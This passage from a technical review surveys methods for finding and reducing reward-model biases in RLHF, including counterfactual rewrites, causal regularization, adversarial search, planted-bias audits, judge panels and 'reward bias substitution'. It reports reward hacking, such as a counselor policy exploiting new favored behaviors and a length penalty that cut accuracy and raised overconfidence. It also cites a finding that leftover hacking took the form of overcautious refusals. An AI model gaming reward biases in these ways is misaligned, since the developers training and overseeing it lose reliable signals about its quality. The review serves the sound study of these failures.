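Gemini's own writing style is another possible gap. Gemini writes both the improved copies, which win, and the worse copies, which lose, so its general style should roughly cancel out. But a habit that appears only when Gemini improves an answer will always be in the winning copy. In the global warming example, the copy with better format begins with a new introductory sentence. Gemini's notes list such a sentence as good for format, but list unnecessary introductions as bad for conciseness. RRM avoids this problem because it doesn't rewrite any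 answers.

Recombination cannot remove artifacts that depend on the prompt. Suppose a reward model favors answers that open by restating the question. When such an answer is paired with another prompt, it restates the wrong question. Only winning answers therefore restate the prompt in RRM's new pairs, so training may strengthen the bias. Agreement with the user's opinion also depends on the prompt, so recombination could fail to remove sycophancy for the same reason. Crome's neutral pairs don't help, because neither answer restates the unrelated question or agrees with an opinion in it.

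A reward model could even satisfy every tie and still have an ordinary style bias. Suppose its score is

relevance × (quality + 0.5 × bold text),

where relevance is 1 for an answer on the topic and 0 otherwise. Two irrelevant answers both score zero, as the label requires, but bold text still adds half a point to every relevant answer. In practice the ties do seem to carry over to relevant answers to some extent, since Crome did worse on both benchmarks without any neutral pairs.

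Srivastava and colleagues also argue from theory that stating only what should matter can cover unnamed biases. In an idealized model, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes, so going from a thousand attributes to a million roughly doubles it. But the proof assumes that edits are perfect and that changing a relevant quality never changes a spurious attribute. Real edits break the second assumption whenever making an answer more complete also makes it longer.

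### Changing the loss

Causal regularization alters the training objective so that the reward depends more on what should matter. Lu and colleagues train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt from an answer. They give it four answers to each of 20,000 prompts, on the theory that what the four share reflects the prompt, while their styles vary. If r is the reward and s is the reconstruction error, the loss for a preferred answer c and a rejected answer d is

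−log σ((r_c − r_d) + k(s_c − s_d)).

In theory, the reward that minimizes this loss is the ordinary reward minus k × s, so an answer scores higher when the prompt is easier to reconstruct from it.

Lu and colleagues' method raised a 9B model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for their version of RRM. For a 2B model, RRM did slightly better. Safety scores fell by one to four points, since a good refusal may have little in common with a harmful request. The losses would probably have been larger if they had not turned off the extra term in extreme cases, about 7% of the 9B model's training pairs. The method also seems likely to reward restating the question, because that makes the prompt very easy to reconstruct.

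Other methods work on the reward model's internal representation. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits this representation into causal and non-causal factors and requires the reward to be invariant to the non-causal ones, citing Veitch and colleagues. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) first isolates latent variables that should be free of bias, then trains the reward model only on those. Neither approach needs a list of biases, but both need some way to tell the factors apart. Lamparth and colleagues argue that preference data alone cannot fully do this, so any guarantee depends on the assumptions behind it.

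*DynaCF* (2026) avoids the writer's style by making altered copies with fixed rules, such as simple substitutions. It then uses the copies to reweight the training examples. For math and code, it also checks that numbers stay the same. But someone has to write the rules, which again requires a list of irrelevant attributes.

### Letting the scores guide the search

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) look for a reward model's mistakes without listing relevant or irrelevant attributes. They start with a language model trained to write answers people prefer. As it writes, they select likely next words that lower the reward, which should produce a good answer with a low score. To find bad answers with high scores, they steer a model trained on reversed preferences toward higher rewards.

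They do this for 5% of the training pairs, keep the answers that reverse the reward model's ranking, and add them to the training data with the correct labels. One dataset grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, compared with 340,296 for RRM. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on this dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another, but with 512 test pairs each, these differences could be due to chance. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also trains on samples designed to fool the reward model, and reports that this makes the model harder to exploit.

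The method's weak point is its assumption that generated answers keep their intended label. Steering a model that writes good answers toward low rewards may produce answers that really are worse, in which case the reward model scored them correctly and retraining introduces an error. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check whether samples still belonged to the intended class, but used the generated answers for training without human review. They also note that the search finds failures without explaining them.

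### Tests on attributes absent from training

Liu and colleagues tested RRM by planting an artifact in the training data. They put "Sure, here is the response:" before 10% of the preferred answers, then added the phrase at random to new answers and had each reward model choose the best of 8 or 64. RRM chose answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model, and a similar test with an emoji gave the same result. This is good evidence that recombination can weaken an unnamed bias, although the phrase was in the training data and did not depend on the prompt.

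Crome was not trained on the edits in reWordBench, which include typos, random web addresses, irrelevant code and spaces around punctuation. These spaces resemble the triple spaces that Wang and colleagues found. Crome did better than the other reward models on 21 of 23 edits. However, by the researchers' measure, its accuracy fell by 19.8% from RewardBench to reWordBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Much of Crome's lead on edited answers therefore reflects its higher accuracy in general.

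Lu and colleagues lengthened answers and then shortened them, much like a double rewrite. The ordinary reward model scored the longer version lower only 24.6% of the time, compared with 48.0% for their model, which is close to the 50% that would mean no preference. Pathmanathan and Huang padded answers and capitalized, repeated or misspelled harmful words. On average, their method reduced the damage from these edits more than RRM did, though not for capitalization. They report an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45%.

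Researchers chose the edits in all of these tests. Reinforcement learning can find weaknesses that no one chose to test for. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used it to test a retrained reward model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They first trained a model to act as a counselor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. During training, another language model listed 20 behaviors that the reward model seemed to encourage too much, such as asking several questions at once.

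Baldo and colleagues then built about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply had none of these behaviors and the other had at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test data barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new counselor against it, the reward kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. Most of the behaviors the counselor exploited this time were new.

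This result is evidence against retraining on a list of known exploits, but only indirect evidence about RRM and Crome, which were designed to avoid such lists. A direct test would be to run the same reinforcement learning against a Crome reward model and see which behaviors spread.

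## What can a clean audit not rule out?

An audit that finds no bias may have missed it. The search may never have generated the right attribute to test. The reference judge may share the bias. The bias may be hard to put into words, or it may become important only when a model trains against the evaluator.

### Planting a bias to see if the search finds it

Researchers can measure what a search misses by giving it an evaluator with a known bias. Wang and colleagues did this with three attributes that a program can detect: opening with a word such as "Sure", using section headers, and using lists. They took an ordinary reward model and added a fixed bonus to the score of every answer that had the attribute. A second copy, which subtracted the same amount from those answers, served as the reference judge. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects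 a reward. Then they checked whether the language model that proposes attributes proposed the planted one.

For the "Sure" opening, the proposer still suggested relevant attributes when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Detection depended more on how common the attribute was in the sampled answers. It was best when many answers had the attribute and many lacked it, and worse when nearly all or nearly none had it. Each detection rate came from only ten runs, so these rates are rough. Ten successes would give a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 100%, and five would give 24% to 76%.

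Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably didn't miss any obvious and pervasive biases, but they doubt that it found everything. The conclusion is reasonable for familiar attributes. However, all three planted attributes are well known, so a language model might suggest them without learning anything from the scores. The search's success under heavy noise supports this explanation, because those scores contained little information about the attribute. A harder test would plant an unusual bias, such as a bonus for answers whose second sentence is a question.

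The test also covers only the first step of the search, so it does not show how many planted biases would survive the later filtering and significance tests. Nor does it show how often mutation would reach an attribute that no sampled answer contains, as it did with triple spaces. Without mutation, rare attributes are easy to miss. If one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that the evaluator rewards, a sample of 200 answers has only an 18% chance of containing it.

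### How much a null result excludes

Once someone has named an attribute, a null result does set a limit on the bias. Suppose a tester edits n answers to n independent prompts and no verdict changes. If the true flip rate were p, the chance of seeing no flips would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest flip rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

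If an audit finds no flips in 300 pairs, the flip rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 300 pairs are 30 rewrites for each of ten prompts, and rewrites of the same prompt tend to flip together, they could provide little more evidence than ten independent pairs, and the flip rate could be as high as 26%.

The 3/n limit applies to a single attribute. A tester who wants 95% confidence in the limits for 50 attributes at once must use a limit of about 6.9/n for each, or 2.3% with 300 pairs. The audit gives no limit for attributes it didn't test.

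A clean result also applies only to the mix of prompts tested. If only six of the 300 prompts ask for how-to guides, seeing no flips is still consistent with a flip rate of up to 39% on how-to guides. An audit could miss Skywork-V2-8B's preference for lists this way, since that preference was strong on how-to prompts and absent on a broad mixture.

Most judges will flip some verdicts, and comparing their flip rate with a rerun baseline is less precise than observing no flips. If 5% of verdicts flip after the edit and 5% flip on a rerun, with 300 pairs in each test, the edit could still cause flips on about 3.5% of pairs.

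### When the reference judge shares the bias

The search by Wang and colleagues reports an attribute only if it raises the reward, R(A) > 0, and the reference judge prefers responses with it less than half the time, J(A) < 0.5. Suppose a confident tone adds 0.5 points to the reward, but careful readers prefer the confident version in only 30% of pairs. The search finds this bias if the reference judge agrees with those readers, but if the judge prefers the confident version in 55% of pairs, the search counts the tone as an improvement.

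An audit can miss a bias even if the judge only partly shares it. Suppose the judge's own preference for confidence raises J(A) from 30% to 48%. The attribute still meets the definition of a bias, but with 240 pairs the standard error is about 3 points, so 48% is not significantly below 50% and the search drops the attribute.

Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge not to matter much if the judge is capable and aligned, and they print examples so that readers can confirm that the biases are undesirable. The examples are a good check on the biases they found, but they cannot reveal biases that the search discarded because of the judge. An auditor should therefore also read a sample of the attributes with high R(A) that the judge approved.

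A stronger judge helps somewhat, but it can still be biased. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on the benchmark LLMBar. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 12% to 15% for MiniMax's models. The bias toward padded answers fell from 0.55 to about 0.13.

Another remedy is a panel of models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent such a panel is. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct label was the majority vote of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges provide

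k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

effective votes. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13 = 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. On a task closer to an evaluator's usual work, choosing the better of two answers from RewardBench, the panel had 2.0 effective votes.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, almost the same accuracy as its best judge. When all nine judges gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time, so unanimous agreement is useful evidence but not proof. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating their individual error rates, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

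Mixing model families does not guarantee independent errors, a conclusion that *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also reached for juries that share a prompt. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four families it tested favored their own family, so a panel's composition affects its verdicts. Balancing the families can offset those preferences, but not errors that all the families share.

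A bias search could, however, flag an attribute for human review whenever any judge on the panel clearly penalizes it, rather than relying on a majority vote. The majority was wrong on 280 of Kohli's items, but at least one of the nine judges had the right label on 229 of them. Flagging on a single judge's result would miss fewer biases than a majority vote, but it would produce more false alarms, because a judge that disagrees with all the others is often wrong.

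Human panels make different errors from models, and their errors seem to be less correlated. Kohli estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators on three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. But people can also share an evaluator's bias. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Hosking and colleagues in which people noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers. Experts can also disagree. In another study cited by Lamparth and colleagues, three psychiatrists rated the same answers with the same rubric, and the reliability of a single rating was only 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement came from incompatible clinical frameworks, according to interviews.

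Checkable tasks avoid the problem because a program or answer key determines which answer is right. They cover math and code well, but a preference for triple spaces in political answers might never appear there. An auditor can extend them by making edits that are guaranteed to be wrong. For example, if a prompt asks about an event the auditor invented, every specific detail about the event is false, so nobody needs a judge to decide whether adding one improves the answer.

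### Biases that are hard to describe

An automated search reports biases as sentences, so it can find only what its proposer can describe. Wang and colleagues define an attribute as a description plus a yes-or-no test of whether an answer fits it. This definition suits a bias involving triple spaces, but not a reward that peaks when sentences average 16 words, or one that depends on a combination of tone, topic and layout.

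Their method also misses some biases that are easy to describe. They discouraged the proposer from suggesting attributes that would require major changes to an answer, because a rewriter cannot make such changes cleanly. They also discarded answers that were still unfinished after 1,024 tokens. So the search could not have found even a strong preference for a certain order of argument, or a strong bias that appears only in long reports.

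A description can also be too narrow. The unsourced quotation from an official turned out to be one case of a wider preference for invented details. If developers had taken the first description literally and retrained the reward model to penalize such quotations, a second audit for quotations would have come back clean, but the model would still have given extra reward to invented dates and casualty figures.

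A description that is too broad can make a bias look smaller than it is. Suppose an evaluator gives an extra point for invented quotations and nothing for other invented details. If one invented detail in ten is a quotation, the average effect of invented details is only 0.1 points. An auditor who finds a bias should therefore test several versions of it, such as a quotation without an official, an official without a quotation, and an invented number without either.

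### When a bias moves instead of disappearing

The most serious gap is what Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They argue that when developers reduce a reward model's dependence on one attribute, the pressure of training can shift onto another.

The simplest fix is to regress the reward on several attributes, find the weight g on length, and subtract g × length from every score. Repeating the regression with the corrected scores on the same data gives length a weight of exactly zero, so the audit is guaranteed to come back clean. But a model trained against the corrected reward produces new answers, in which the attributes can be related differently. Developers measure the fix on a fixed set of prompts and answers (the audit distribution), but its consequences appear in the answers the model gives after training (the policy-induced distribution). Lamparth and colleagues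 call this the measurement-versus-optimization gap.

They classify the consequences by comparing a model trained against the original reward with one trained against the corrected reward. They check whether true quality rose or fell, and whether the average level of any other irrelevant attribute changed.

| True quality | No other irrelevant attribute changed | Another irrelevant attribute changed |
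|---|---|---|
| Rose | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A successful correction is "contaminated" if it also changes another trait in either direction, so a length correction that also made answers less overconfident would count. The outcome can also depend on the audit data, since a correction fitted to human preferences may behave differently from one fitted to an AI judge's.

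### Why no audit score can tell the outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish among successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every audited answer.

The proof constructs four situations that look identical in the audit. In all four, each answer has three numerical features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. True quality is the third feature alone, but the reward model adds up all three. The features are uncorrelated in the audit data, and the fix removes length, leaving confidence plus quality. Any score based on these shared facts is therefore the same in all four situations.

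The situations differ only in the model's behavior before training, when its longer answers tend to be better in one situation and worse in another. When the features follow a normal distribution, training against a reward with weights c shifts their averages to Σc/β, where Σ contains the correlations in the starting model's answers and β is the usual penalty strength. Removing the weight on length therefore subtracts each other feature's correlation with length, divided by β, from that feature's average.

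| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | Slightly positive | −0.5/β | Slightly negative | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

The first two columns are correlations in the starting model's answers. If shorter answers tended to be more confident, the first correlation would be negative, and removing the reward for length would make the model more confident.

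Adding more attributes or test pairs to the audit doesn't help, because the audit lacks information about the model that will train against the reward. But the theorem shows only that such situations exist, not that they are common. It also assumes that the audit answers come from a source other than the starting model. If they come from that model and β is known, an auditor can estimate the results of training by weighting each answer by e^(reward/β). This often fails in practice. At a β of 0.02, an answer that scores one point higher gets e^50 times the weight, so a single answer could determine the whole estimate.

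Audits that use only rankings also can't detect a change in the scale of the scores. If a fix doubles every score, the rankings stay the same, but training behaves as if β had been cut in half. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after a fix.

They prove that an auditor who also examines both trained models' answers can identify the outcome. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by changes in those answers. It assumes that rewards and attributes are bounded, that no attribute duplicates others, and that each can vary while the others stay fixed. The last assumption is only roughly true of text, since a five-word answer cannot contain twenty bullet points. The auditor also needs a measure of true quality and a list of irrelevant attributes. If the list covers only length, confidence and sycophancy, the audit can show at most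 that the bias did not move to confidence or sycophancy. Even then, the method compares only averages, so it misses changes that cancel out.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

To see whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against Skywork-V2-8B. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds. The table gives the average results. TriviaQA, unlike MMLU, asks factual questions without answer options. The last row is the probability that the model states higher confidence in a random correct answer than in a random wrong one.

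| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

At λ = 8, the model was more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. Training without the penalty had caused neither change, so the penalty was responsible. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both changes and called the penalty a success.

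The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence that the bias moved to confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution and attribute it to the penalty discouraging hedging, which reward models already tend to penalize. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence in the trained model's answers, and they did not measure refusals. The accuracy loss could be mostly overcorrection, alongside a small rise in confidence.

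The size of the loss is also uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and the experiment used only one starting model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Sycophancy did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues also cite Miao and colleagues, who applied a similar penalty to other models and found that the remaining reward hacking took the form of overcautious refusals. That finding was qualitative, but it suggests that developers cannot assume they know what form the remaining bias will take.

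### Published fixes under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published length corrections on five reward models. Each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to the same prompt, a simple substitute for training. One fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. This correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all AlpacaEval answers.

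But the average size of the correlation among answers to the same prompt rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For the smallest Skywork model, it went from +0.09 to −0.23, so a mild preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones. The two measures can differ because the first mixes answers to different prompts, and some prompts get both longer answers and higher scores. Selection and training compare answers to the same prompt, so the second measure is the relevant one.

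In practice, the correction lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval for two reward models and raised it for two others, by less than two points each time. On grade-school math, one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The other correction, the linear edit by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, moved the same-prompt correlation toward zero in all five models on AlpacaEval. It improved the win rate for four of them, so a correction can still work under selection, but the fifth model's win rate fell to 46.2%.

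Such checks are rare. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias and found that none reported enough evidence to certify success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though two of these results come from the survey's own retests. Another 12 reported that the trained model improved, but not whether other irrelevant attributes had changed. The remaining 13 did not measure the trained model's true quality. Fixes that lack this evidence may still work.

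Audit scores do give some information about how training will turn out. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N selection results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results. A developer could reasonably use such scores to reject poor reward models, but not to choose between two good ones.

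### What an audit report should state

"No bias found" means little without the details of the search. A useful report would give:

- the attributes tested and, for each type of prompt, the number of independent prompts and the largest effect that the data still allow
- the topics, answer lengths and models that any automated search covered, and how often it found planted biases, including rare and unfamiliar ones
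- the reference judge, and the results with another judge, with people or on checkable tasks
- the exact description of each bias, and which broader and narrower versions the auditors tried
- whether the auditors tested answers from a model trained or selected with the evaluator, and how length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness changed.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting models with different origins, because their theorem shows that the same fix can succeed with one and fail with another. They also recommend measuring quality with a judge that has a different specification from the training reward. Automated searches can suggest more attributes to track, but auditors have to measure those attributes again in the trained model's answers.

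The conclusions a user can draw from a clean audit depend on how they will use the evaluator. Suppose padding changes none of a judge's verdicts on 300 independent prompts. On a leaderboard with the same mix of prompts and similar answers, padding could plausibly change at most about 1% of verdicts. If all those changes favored one of two evenly matched models, its rating would rise by about 7 Elo points, which is too small to matter in most comparisons.

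A clean audit calls for much more caution when the reward model is used for training. Suppose an audit estimates that padding has an average effect of zero. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.7 points across 300 answers, the 95% interval is about ±0.08 points. At a β of 0.02, a real advantage of 0.08 points would multiply the odds of a padded answer over an equally good unpadded one by e^4, or about 55. An audit before training can therefore miss a bias large enough to change the trained model's behavior, so developers also need to test answers sampled during training.
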